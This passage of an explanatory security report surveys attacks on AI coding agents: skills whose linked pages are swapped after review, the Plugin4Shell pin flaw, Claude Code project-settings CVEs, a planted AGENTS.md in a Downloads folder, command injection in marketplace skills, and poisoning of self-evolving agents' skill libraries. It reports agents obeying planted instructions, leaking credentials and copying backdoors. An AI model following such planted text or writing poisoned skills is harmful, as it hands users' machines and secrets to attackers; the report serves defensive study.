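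According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. The repository accepted it after a few days, and the skill then benefited from the repository's star count. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. During this time, the page led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried passed the skill because each one checked only the submitted files. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a script that only sent AIR the user's email address.

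AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts. AIR counted the emails that came back, so this should be the number of agents that followed the changed page's instructions, which is more informative than the installation totals for the Paperclip skills. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of agents that opened the page and refused.

Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure, and the company has an interest in a large one. It sells a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers, and it came out of stealth in September with $50 million in funding, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). AIR has also started describing the test in stronger terms. Its September notice says that it "seized control" of the agents, although its script only collected email addresses.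 A hostile script could have done far more, depending on what each agent could access, but the test doesn't show how many of the 26,000 agents had useful limits on that access.

The method is better established than the number. The Hacker News notes that real campaigns had already used the method for months, placing a clean skill in the marketplace and hosting the malware on an outside site. Hoppe found the test skill's file still available in the marketplace repository in September, three months after AIR had publicly explained what it was.

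A careful reviewer could have caught this skill, because the file contained the page's address and the address wasn't Google's. But checking who owns an address wouldn't help if the page belonged to an honest company and an attacker broke into its website after the review.

Many skills depend on outside material. AIR's survey of 142,836 skills found 17,822, or about one in eight, that referred to outside instructions it considered untrusted. PromptArmor found an external package or web address in 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills. PromptArmor's share is probably higher because it includes any package or address, whoever runs it. Neither figure is a count of malicious skills, since a skill may mention a page that the agent never opens, or may need outside data such as today's exchange rate. *Technical Report* (2026), on threats in the skill ecosystem, puts outside addresses and dependencies that could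 control an agent in a separate risk class, rated medium.

### When a tool description changes

MCP servers allow a version of the same attack. The model reads a server's tool descriptions to decide which tool to use and how, so the descriptions can influence the agent even before it calls a tool. The server's owner can send different descriptions after the check.

Suppose the expense-report skill converts currencies with a tool on a remote server. The employee approved the tool when its description listed only an amount and two currencies as inputs. If the description later added the whole receipt, the agent might well send it, even though nothing in the skill's folder had changed.

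Red Hat (2026) points out that when a Claude Code plugin uses a server, a change to what the server returns doesn't touch the plugin's repository, so it isn't reviewed and doesn't trigger the automatic tests that a code change would. A plugin can specify the server's exact address, but the address stays the same when the content changes.

A product could save the descriptions the user approved and ask for approval again if one changes. This would catch the new text in the currency example. It wouldn't catch a server that kept its old description and started returning false exchange rates, or one that put instructions to the agent in its results. If the server runs on the user's computer, the product can also keep the server program at a known version, which helps unless the program gets its descriptions or results from somewhere else.

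### What pinning does

Pinning ties an installation to one reviewed version. How well it works depends on how the version is identified. If a marketplace entry names a branch of a repository, such as "main", users get whatever is newest there. The repository's owner can usually also move a label such as "v1.2" to different code, even though it looks more definite than a branch name.

The safest common choice is a commit hash. Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, calculates this 40-character string from a project's files and history. Any change to the files produces a different hash, so the owner can't quietly attach the old one to new code.

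Pinning a plugin this way should protect users against a stolen account or a publisher who turns hostile, because the new code would have a new hash and the marketplace would still point to the old one. Libraries need their own pins, as SafeDep's demonstration shows: a hash for the skill would keep the script unchanged, but the script would still request the newest version of the library. Pinning that library might not be enough either, since it may use other libraries that also need pinning.

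### Plugin4Shell

A pin also depends on the agent checking what it receives. In September 2026 AIR disclosed that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files they received belonged to it. The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, let someone who controlled a plugin's repository supply different code while the installation still looked correctly pinned.

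The flaw removed a protection against people who controlled a plugin, such as a thief with a maintainer's account or the new owner of an old project. It was no use to an attacker without that control. A company could have reviewed a plugin, pinned it and installed it from a marketplace it trusted, and still have run code that nobody had looked at.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool had described pinned installations as immune to later changes in a repository. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. Trent links this to the automatic updates in Claude Code and Codex, which could let an attacker replace a harmless plugin that was already installed.

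AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents reflects how many people use the four products, not how many attackers could easily have reached. AIR says a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from hosts such as GitHub, which already reject what the attack needs. Only Gemini CLI was vulnerable to a different form, so users of the other three agents were apparently at risk mainly from plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR objects that such a rule would ban hosts that the agents officially support and would do nothing for Gemini CLI. It concludes that only a change to the agents themselves can fully solve the problem.

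AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages.

| Agent | State of the fix | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it in August |
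| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for one |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR that it is retiring the product |

OpenAI's changelog is the clearest confirmation from a vendor. For Claude Code, AIR is the only source linking the flaw to that version. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* had reached version 2.1.277 by 18 September, so anyone who kept the program up to date would have had the fix for months before hearing of the problem. Gemini CLI is the worst case, because Google has moved most of its users to another product and those who stay will remain exposed.

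None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier used to track software flaws. A company that relies on advisories and CVE numbers to decide what to update could easily have missed the flaw.

### Binding approval to the contents

One proposed remedy goes further than pinning and attaches the user's approval to a hash of the skill's contents. When the user approves a package *P*, the product calculates and stores its hash, H(*P*). Before it loads the skill again, it hashes the files that are now on the computer, *P′*, and continues only if

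H(*P′*) = H(*P*)

With a modern hash function, an attacker has no practical way to make different files that pass this test. The test checks the files themselves, not the version the agent asked for, so it would have stopped Plugin4Shell. It works against stolen accounts and hostile updates for the same reason.

If the product repeats the test every time it loads a skill, it can also stop the delayed attacks described in *SkillHarm*, where a skill alters its own installed files. A harmless skill that keeps notes or settings in its own folder would also fail the test, so its author would have to store them somewhere else.

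AIR's demonstration would have passed the test every time, because the skill's files never changed. The hash covers only those files, *P*, but what an agent does also depends on *R*, everything it fetches while it works. The hash doesn't cover SafeDep's library or a tool description on a remote server either.

Authors can close part of this gap by moving material from *R* into *P*. A skill can list a hash for every library it uses, or include a copy of the documentation instead of a link. When the repository accepted AIR's skill, the page still led to Google's real documentation, so a copy made that day would have been harmless. The copy would also have gone out of date, which is a drawback for a tool that changes often. Some material, such as exchange rates, search results and incoming email, can't be copied in advance.

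The main drawback is that somebody has to approve every update. A user with 20 skills, each updated once a month (invented numbers, but not extreme ones), would have 240 updates to approve a year, and few people would read the 200th as closely as the first. The hash doesn't help them decide, since it shows only that something has changed. Security fixes would also have to wait for approval.

A company can reduce this work by reviewing each update once for everybody. With 1,000 employees who use the same 20 skills, it would make 240 decisions a year instead of 240,000. The Hacker News similarly recommends a single source of skills that the company controls and rechecks whenever anything changes.

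A reviewer could also wait before approving an update, in case somebody else finds a problem first. In the campaign against Paperclip users, a one-day delay would have avoided the attacker's two PyPI packages but not the malicious skills, which suggests that waiting works better for ordinary packages than for skills.

Automatic checks on updates, which Badhe and colleagues tested, could spare people some of these decisions. A product might ask for new approval only when an update adds a script or changes an instruction, and not when it corrects spelling. But the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, because replacing a single web address can let someone else control what the agent reads.

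## What can an attacker do by supplying only content that the agent reads?

An attacker with content-only access only has to supply an email, web page, document or code repository that the agent will read. The skill contains nothing malicious, and its author and the marketplace are honest. A product can freeze a skill's files, and often its libraries and documentation, but it can't freeze emails that haven't arrived yet. In the November 2026 study of ClawHub by Li, Guo and colleagues, this attacker wants to run commands or read credentials on the user's machine, with the user's authority.

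An agent may obey instructions planted in an email even if it has no skills installed. If it does have a skill, a programming mistake in one of the skill's scripts may also let the attacker's text run as a command.

### How an ordinary flaw becomes dangerous

Suppose the expense-report skill has a script that files each receipt under the shop's name. SKILL.md contains the command for running the script, with a blank for the name. The agent reads the name on the receipt, fills in the blank and runs the command.

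The script pastes the shop's name from the receipt into a longer command and passes the result to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell processes the name as part of the command, so if the name includes a command of its own, the shell runs that too.

Programmers have known about this mistake, called command injection, for decades. It does little harm in a script that people run by hand, since they have no reason to attack their own computers. But an agent takes its input from material that strangers wrote, so when it runs the same script, it can let a stranger run commands on the user's machine.

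Some skills run code that a language model has just written. Li, Guo and colleagues describe one that sends excerpts of an e-book to a model, gets back a short program for finding the chapters, and runs it. An attacker who plants instructions in the book could change that program, which would have access to the user's SSH keys and to secrets stored by other skills. Each step works as the skill's author intended, so there may be no obvious bug to fix.

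Skill authors sometimes write the dangerous step into their instructions. Of the skills that the researchers' software flagged for this kind of flaw, 9.6% included instructions for the agent to pass outside content or user input to the vulnerable script, while 4.1% of other skills included similar instructions.

### Flaws in ClawHub's honest skills

The researchers collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and screened them with software that traces where a script's input ends up. They then spent about two person-months manually reviewing all 3,428 cases that the four main detectors flagged.

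The manual review mattered because most of the warnings were wrong. The software flagged 848 skills as letting agent input run as code, and the reviewers confirmed 315 of them, or 0.6% of the marketplace. The true number is higher, because a later search of two more types of JavaScript file added 32 skills and the main scan didn't cover shell scripts. The reviewers disagreed more often about these flaws than about the other kinds, mainly over whether the agent or the machine's owner controlled a value. But in the sample that both reviewers labelled, they agreed from the start on every skill in the final count.

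Known flaws in libraries were far more common but much less useful to an attacker. Of the 3,128 skills whose library versions the researchers could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a publicly known flaw. In 78.3% of those 1,555 skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill, and a fixed version of the library nearly always existed. After six months, authors had upgraded or removed the library in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had received a new version.

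Agent input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. Many skills never load a library they list, or don't use the part with the flaw. Other flaws let an attacker crash a server, which doesn't affect an agent that isn't running one. Of those 47 skills, only five had a type of library flaw that the study counts as relevant to agents, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

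The researchers also tested 40 cases in a sandbox by feeding harmless test commands to the skills. The commands worked against 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code and none of 14 flaws in libraries. The other four cases involved leaked credentials. The researchers chose the cases to cover different kinds of flaw, so 21 in 22 is not an estimate for the whole marketplace. Because the commands went directly to the skills, the test did not show whether an agent would pass on hostile input.

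Skills written without malicious intent can also expose users. Anything a script prints goes into the agent's context, including passwords and keys, and an attacker could plant instructions in a document the agent reads later, telling it to send those credentials out. The reviewers confirmed 22 skills that print a real credential and estimated that the marketplace had about 125 more. They also estimated that 910 skills contain a risky installation command in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 in separate installer scripts. An agent that reads SKILL.md might run such a command without the user asking.

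In total, 381 skills had a confirmed code flaw, a reachable library flaw or a leaked credential. Six months later, 83% of them were still on ClawHub. They had 529,181 downloads between them, although automatic copying by other sites inflates that number.

### The skill's flaw or the agent's shell?

The researchers tested whether an agent would pass on hostile input by giving it 200 skills, drawn at random from those their software had flagged for code flaws. Each skill came with outside content containing a harmless test command. They tried each skill three times with the command alone and three times with an added instruction to the agent. The command ran with 97 of the skills (48.5%).

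In 95 of those 97 cases, the agent's own shell ran the command before the skill started, because the agent launched skills through a shell and pasted the attacker's text into the command line. This is the same mistake as in the receipt script. The skill's code therefore made no difference, and the reviewers found no exploitable flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

The researchers then reran the 97 skills in two ways. When the agent launched them through a shell again, the command ran with 92 of them. When it instead used a tool that starts a script directly and passes the text purely as data, the command ran with only 10, all of which had a flaw that the reviewers had confirmed.

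Those 10 skills are 5.0% of the 200. This is the share that an attacker could still exploit without the agent's shell, not the share whose flaws caused the damage in the original test.

| Result | Skills with a confirmed flaw | Skills without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Command ran, but not through a flaw in the skill | 31 | 56 | 87 |
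| Input reached the risky code, but missing software stopped it | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| A check inside the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Input never reached the risky code | 13 | 54 | 67 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Only 10 of the 70 skills with a confirmed flaw let the command through that flaw, a much lower share than in the sandbox. The 5.0% is a minimum because the researchers didn't install the software that 18 skills were missing and test them again.

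### Which one needs fixing?

Repairing the skills would help, but changing the agent would help much more. In the rerun, launching scripts directly cut successful attacks from 92 to 10 without a change to any skill. If skill authors had instead repaired every skill and the agent had stayed the same, the command would still have run with at least 82 of the 200 skills, because those attacks needed only the agent's shell.

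Li, Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that products run a skill's documented commands without a shell. They advise skill authors to check input as soon as a script receives it, and marketplaces to prioritize flaws in a skill's own code over library warnings. A marketplace that put library warnings first would investigate 1,555 skills, of which 47 have a reachable flaw, and overlook most of the 315.

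Launching scripts directly prevents the shell from interpreting data as a command, but an agent misled by a planted instruction can still run a harmful command itself. Few coding products could remove the shell altogether, because agents also use it for much legitimate work, such as combining several programs.

The 48.5% figure is a poor guide to today's products because the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a pilot test with five skills, the larger GPT-4o refused input that was recognisably code but was less reliable with input that looked ordinary. A newer model would probably detect more attacks, but a product that puts unchecked text into a shell command still relies on the model to detect every one.

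The study also sampled only flagged skills, which make up less than 2% of ClawHub. Attacks through the agent's shell don't depend on a flaw in the skill, so they might also work with many unflagged skills, but the study didn't test this.

### Instructions and settings that come with a project

A code repository is outside content too, but coding agents read some of its files automatically. When a session starts, an agent looks in the project folder for a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which developers use to explain how the project works and how to test it. The agent adds the file's text to its prompt, where it stays for the whole session, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026). *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories.

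The agent may receive a stranger's text this way as guidance for its work. *Bad Memory* (2026) warns that an agent may trust malicious text in these files. Like skills, the files are useless if the agent ignores them.

A repository can also contain settings for the agent. The product applies these itself, so the language model can't refuse them. Claude Code's main protection is to ask whether the user trusts the folder. The Hacker News points out that settings files trigger this question but a README doesn't.

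Newer models can still be attacked through hostile repositories. In July 2026, two researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on Claude Code and Codex, which they had set to check software for security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack let them run their own code through both products, with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

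### The Claude Code flaws

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws they found in Claude Code. Each let a project's settings do something the user hadn't knowingly approved. Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published the details in February 2026. The table adds a later flaw, *CVE-2026-40068*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

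| Flaw | What a hostile project could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No CVE number | Run commands once the user had accepted a trust question that didn't mention them | August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Run commands before the user had answered the question | September 2025, version 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Send the user's API key to the attacker before the user had answered | December 2025, version 2.0.65 |
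| CVE-2026-40068 | Bypass the question and run commands, if the attacker could guess a folder the user already trusted | Version 2.1.84 |

An API key identifies a paying customer to Anthropic, so a thief could run up the customer's bill. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could also give access to files a whole team had stored in a shared workspace. GitHub rated this flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*. That seems low for a team that shares important files, but about right for one developer who can quickly cancel the key.

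Each of these attacks required the victim to open a hostile project in Claude Code. The official records of the two flaws, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* and *CVE-2026-21852*, listed no known attacks when they first appeared.

Anthropic now delays the project's tool servers and Claude Code's own network requests until the user answers the trust question. It addressed the flaw without a CVE number by making the warning clearer. The project's automatic commands still run if the user accepts the warning, so the protection depends on people reading a message that appears whenever they open an unfamiliar project.

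Criminals already use project files in similar ways. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a malicious file in a fake coding challenge that downloads and runs an attacker's code when someone opens the project in an editor. The attack resembles campaigns against IT workers that researchers often attribute to North Korea. Google's analysts also found two settings files that redirect Claude Code's traffic, including prompts and source code, to obscure third-party services. These files are weaker evidence of an attack, since a user might have installed one deliberately to get cheaper access to the model.

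### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever reported a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. According to Forever's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the file contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package from npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

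Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder, but a website is a plausible source because Forever showed that a web page can save a file there without a click. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page and received a harmless version of the file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it automatically and showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval.

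The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder, perhaps to tidy it up. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Because the trust applies to the folder, it covers files that arrive later. Following the file's instructions, Codex then changed settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would also run the attacker's command.

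Forever says Codex ran the malicious command in more than 90% of its tests. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. David notes that the package belongs to a campaign that spreads Windows malware, while the planted file relied on a Mac feature. It is therefore unclear how much harm the package would have done on a Mac.

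For Claude Code, Forever wrote its own file, which had the agent redirect its traffic to a server that Forever controlled. This exposed the user's login token in about half of the tests. The attack resembles CVE-2026-21852, but the agent changed the setting itself after the session began, so the fix for that CVE didn't apply. The two success rates come from different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer one product is than the other.

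Forever also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so the share of employees who do this could be much smaller.

A product could refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted folder, or ask the user before it obeys an instruction file that has appeared since the last session. Either change would leave AGENTS.md working normally in real projects. Forever is therefore too generous to OpenAI and Anthropic in arguing that they have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed.

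### Are these supply-chain attacks?

Donenfeld and Vanunu call the Claude Code flaws a supply-chain problem because hostile settings can spread through channels that developers trust. An attacker might include a settings file in a useful proposed change to a project, publish an attractive project of their own, or use a stolen account to alter a company's code. Reviewers tend to check settings files less carefully than program code.

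The label "supply-chain attack" fits when the victim relies on the project. A developer who downloads a code library and works on it with an agent relies on a supplier's product, which the attacker has tampered with. If the attacker altered a legitimate project after the developer first checked it, the attacker had post-review access, even though the agent only had to read a file.

The label fits the Downloads case poorly. If the file came from a website, the victim didn't choose a supplier or install anything, and the attacker needed just content-only access to deliver the instructions. The malicious npm package was a separate, conventional part of the attack and required publishing access. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a similar mixture, in which agents at real companies installed packages named in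 online guidance.

A clear supply-chain attack could also deliver the same file. NVIDIA researchers found that a compromised library could plant AGENTS.md instructions for Codex, although an attacker in that position can already run code on the machine.

An attack in which a malicious receipt exploits a flaw in a non-malicious skill is harder to classify. The attacker doesn't tamper with anything in the supply chain, but Li, Guo and colleagues count such flaws as part of the supply-chain attack surface, which is reasonable because the user got the vulnerable code through a marketplace. If the command runs in the agent's own shell, as it nearly always did in their live test, the vulnerable part belongs to the agent, and the skill only created the situation in which the command ran.

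## What happens when agents write their own skills from past work?

Self-evolving agents write skills from records of their own finished tasks. An attacker with experience access can influence those records and thus, without publishing or editing a skill, shape one that the agent loads months later.

### How a finished task becomes a skill

People still write most skills by hand. The reason to automate the job is that an agent starts each task from the same model and the same prompt, so it can repeat yesterday's mistakes. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a commercial service that turns past work into skills. They work for Zep, the company that sells it. With expense reports, it would run roughly like this:

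1. The agent's software saves each finished report as a trajectory, with the tool calls, their results and the outcome in order.
2. A language model summarises each trajectory. Another step compares successful ones and proposes a new skill, or a change to an old one, and cites the events that support each claim.
3. A separate model role checks the claims against the evidence, while ordinary code checks that the cited events exist.
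4. Scanners look for personal data and for instructions that came from tool output. If the skill passes, the service adds it to the agent's library, by default without asking anyone.
5. The next time someone wants an expense report, the agent searches the library, finds the skill and follows it.

Research systems do much the same with fewer checks. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* expresses one round of learning as

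S′ = S ⊕ E(F(T), S)

where T is the pool of trajectories, F is a filter, E is the model that writes the skills, S is the current library and ⊕ means applying the update. An attacker with experience access changes only part of T. The filter and the skill writer then work as their designers intended.

This matters because an agent should not follow instructions in a receipt, but once E has turned something from the receipt into a skill, the agent is supposed to follow it.

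The attacker's material still has to pass the filter. The skill writer then has to treat the unwanted behaviour as a lesson worth keeping, and the behaviour has to remain in the final text. The second step is the main obstacle, because a good skill writer leaves out accidents and one-off events.

### Choosing or contributing the records

The attacker in *SkillPoison* can select and annotate up to 15 genuine successes. An employee who picks the examples for a company's agent would have this access. *SkillPoison* tests two systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, on two benchmarks about sentence meaning and one about writing data-analysis code.

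The attack counts as successful on a task only if the agent answers correctly with a skill learned from ordinary successes, but with the poisoned skill gives a wrong answer that shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. By this measure, the attack worked on 17.9% to 95.7% of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have got right.

Both extremes come from the same benchmark, in which the agent must decide whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. AutoSkill had the low rate and Trace2Skill the high one. Trace2Skill's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 3.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The two rates probably differ in part because Trace2Skill loaded the skill for every task, whereas AutoSkill loaded it only when a search found it relevant.

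These rates assume a powerful attacker, one who chose everything the skill was based on. With five records instead of 15, the rates on Trace2Skill fell from 36.6–95.7% to 13.8–34.0%. The researchers also left out types of task unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, and the main results come from a single model.

On one of the language benchmarks, removing the attacker's notes raised AutoSkill's accuracy from 24% to 96%, about the same as with no attack. On the coding benchmark, removing them made almost no difference. A system that ignored contributors' notes on their own records would therefore stop some of these attacks but not all.

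The attacker in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* is an ordinary contributor to a shared pool of records. The main test used SkillClaw, which combines sessions from many users and sends the resulting skills back to all of them. When the attacker controlled three of the 30 records, the new skill contained the attacker's behaviour, such as sending out sensitive data or deleting source files, in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with two other models. The rate on Trace2Skill was 61.5%.

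The number of matching records mattered more than their share of the pool. In a smaller test with a pool of 30 records, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one matching record, 21 with two, and all 25 with three. With three matching records in a pool of 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25. A skill writer looks for patterns, and three records that agree look like a pattern, so adding honest users' records to the pool gives less protection than one might expect.

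The 91.0% measures how many skills were poisoned, not harm, because no agent acted on them. The researchers also switched off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw, and the main test covered only one spreadsheet skill. However, users might not notice a poisoned skill, because an agent with one scored 20% on 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18% for an agent without one.

*SkillPoison* retested this attack and the one from *SkillJack*, with nine attempts for each pairing of attack and system. Only 3 of the 36 attempts produced a skill with the complete behaviour, and none of those came from the shared-pool attack. Nine attempts per pairing are too few to establish a failed replication, and in the same paper's main results, the shared-pool attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on one benchmark. Together, these results suggest that the attacks' success depends heavily on the task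 and the system.

### Planting a record or only submitting tasks

*SkillJack* starts with poisoned records already in the learning material. It tested two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, and counted an attack as successful if the agent's search picked a skill that automatic checks flagged as breaking a policy. Attacks succeeded in 56.2% of 32 tasks with SkillX and 89.2% of 65 tasks with Anything2Skill.

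These rates are a poor guide to what would happen in a normal library. In the SkillX test, 305 of the 356 skills were poisoned, and in the other test all 30 were. An agent searching a library like that will often pick a poisoned skill whatever the attacker does. With Anything2Skill, the search returned a poisoned skill for 95% of harmless tasks too. The study's results on detection and on deleting records are more useful.

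*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) fed poisoned interaction histories to three systems, which stored harmful skills in 43.5% to 54.6% of cases, depending on the type of attack.

The least access an attacker can have is that of an ordinary user, who submits tasks and reads the replies. Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) gave their attacker only this access in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*. The attacker can't see or edit the trajectories, or choose which ones the system learns from. The attacker wants the agent to write a skill with a backdoor that adds an unwanted action to later tasks.

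An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the later task correctly and also took the unwanted action. Averaged over three benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 45.6% of the tasks that met the condition on the SkillOpt system and 51.1% on Trace2Skill. With GPT-5.5, the rate was about 70% on both. Submitting tasks was nearly as effective on these systems as writing the backdoor straight into the skill file, which had a 51.7% success rate with the original model.

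In each batch, 20 of the 40 records came from attack tasks, which is a lot for one user of a busy service. With only five, the attack still worked 39.4% of the time on SkillOpt. The unwanted actions were harmless stand-ins, such as writing a marker into a spreadsheet. Half the test tasks also met the attacker's condition by design, whereas a real attacker would have to wait for another user's task to meet it.

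Luo and colleagues also tested models with built-in safeguards. The attack success rate fell from 53.9% to 43.3% with the safeguard version of a smaller OpenAI model, but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% with the safeguard version of a larger one.

| Study | What the attacker controls | How much of the material was the attacker's | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillPoison* | Which genuine successes the agent learns from, and notes on them | All 15 records | A right answer becomes wrong in the intended way | 17.9–95.7% |
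| *When Experience Becomes Instruction* | Their own records in a shared pool | 3 of 30 records | The skill's text contains the behaviour | 61.5% and 91.0% |
| *SkillJack* | Records that reach the learning material | 305 of 356 skills; all 30 skills | The search picks a skill that breaks a policy | 56.2% and 89.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | The tasks they submit | 20 of 40 records | The task is done correctly, with the unwanted action | 45.6% and 51.1% |

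### When an agent copies a malicious skill

An attacker can also publish a malicious skill that the agent reads as an example while writing its own. The agent copies the harmful part into its new skill without ever running the original. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-poisoning. The attacker needs only publishing access, but the agent itself writes the harmful skill that runs.

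The researchers added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave the agent 153 real software problems. For each problem, the agent saw the five closest matches in the library and wrote a new tool. Depending on which of six models it used, the agent stored a new skill containing material copied from the malicious ones for 20.3% to 41.8% of the problems. Nearly all the copies ran and contacted the researchers' test server.

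The planted skills were designed to encourage copying. Even without that design, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks through ordinary imitation.

In the 153 tasks, an agent would naturally look for tools. Over the benchmark's full 500 tasks, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 25.8%, compared with 41.8% on the 153. Wu and colleagues use "skill" to mean code that the agent has written and stored, not a folder built around a SKILL.md file, so their results may not carry over to that format.

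Most of the systems in these studies are research software. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing everyday products when they repeated their test in OpenHands and Claude Code, where they got similar rates.

Their simplest defence is a short instruction added to the system prompt. It cut the rate to at most 1.8% in the main tests and 6.7% in the worst case, which was one task in a group of 15, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The instruction also worked against several rewritten versions of the attack, but the researchers didn't test an attacker who had its exact wording and practised against it. Vaguer warnings left the rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 30%. The instruction seems to work because it targets this attack specifically, so it might be less effective against a different one.

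### Why deleting the source may not remove the harm

A skill is a separate file from the records of past work it was written from, so deleting those records leaves the skill in place. *SkillJack* tested this on 25 tasks. The poisoned skills took effect in 10 tasks before the researchers deleted the source records and in 8 afterwards. The drop may be chance, since the deletion didn't change the skills.

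More learning doesn't necessarily remove a bad rule either. After Luo and colleagues attacked SkillOpt, they had it learn from clean tasks for up to five more rounds. The attack's success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%.

In the copying attack, the harm can grow after the planted skills are removed. Wu and colleagues removed their eight planted skills after the first round and let the agent run for five more, replacing half its library each round with skills it had just written. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced a malicious skill rose to 68%, about twice the starting rate. Three of the six models stayed infected, while the infection collapsed at once in two others and faded slowly in the last.

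The paper explains the difference with a formula like those used for epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here q is how many times later tasks retrieve a given bad skill in one round, c is the chance that the agent copies it each time, and φ is the share of new skills that survive in the library. The result, ρ, is the average number of new bad skills each bad skill produces. If tasks retrieve a bad skill five times in a round, the agent copies it 40% of the time, and half the copies survive, then ρ = 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, and the infection just sustains itself. With six retrievals, ρ is 1.2 and the infection can grow.

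DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied most readily, but its infection died out because it wrote skills so specialised that later tasks didn't retrieve them. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general-purpose tools, which unrelated tasks kept retrieving. This is a problem for designers, because the generality that makes a skill worth keeping also helps an infected one spread.

The formula explains the results better than it predicts them. The researchers' estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro implied that its infection would last.

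The infection also spreads further when the library changes faster. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro where the planted skills stayed available, the infection didn't grow when new skills replaced a quarter of the library each round. At half, it levelled off at about 53% of tasks. At three-quarters, it had reached 60.1% by the fifth round and was still rising.

A similar loop could occur with task records. An agent that follows a poisoned skill leaves new records of the same behaviour, which the system could wrongly treat as independent confirmation. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* raises this possibility but covers only one round of learning.

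### Why checks on submitted skills miss the agent's own

In an attack through task records, nobody submits a skill, so a marketplace has nothing to check. The copying attack does involve a submitted skill, but checking it helps only if the check keeps it out. Wu and colleagues break down the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as follows:

P(copied) = P(read) × P(copied, once read) = 0.784 × 0.533 = 0.418

A marketplace check can lower only the first factor, because it doesn't change the chance of copying once a planted skill gets through and the agent reads it. Blocking most planted skills isn't enough, since even a single one led to copying in 19.6% of tasks.

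A blocklist of skill names can't catch the copies, because the agent renames them. The researchers tested one listing every planted skill, and it flagged none of 275 copies. A code scanner caught 85% of the copies, but it also flagged 19% of the agent's harmless skills, and a small change to the attacker's code defeated it.

Checking where a skill came from doesn't help much either. In these attacks, the victim's own system made the skill, so the check would correctly show a trusted producer.

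It seems better to check the records of past work before the system rewrites them as skills. In *SkillJack*, a language model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX produced from them. Checking the records would do little against the attack in *SkillPoison*, where every record is a real success and the harm comes from applying its lesson too widely.

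### Recording the evidence behind each skill

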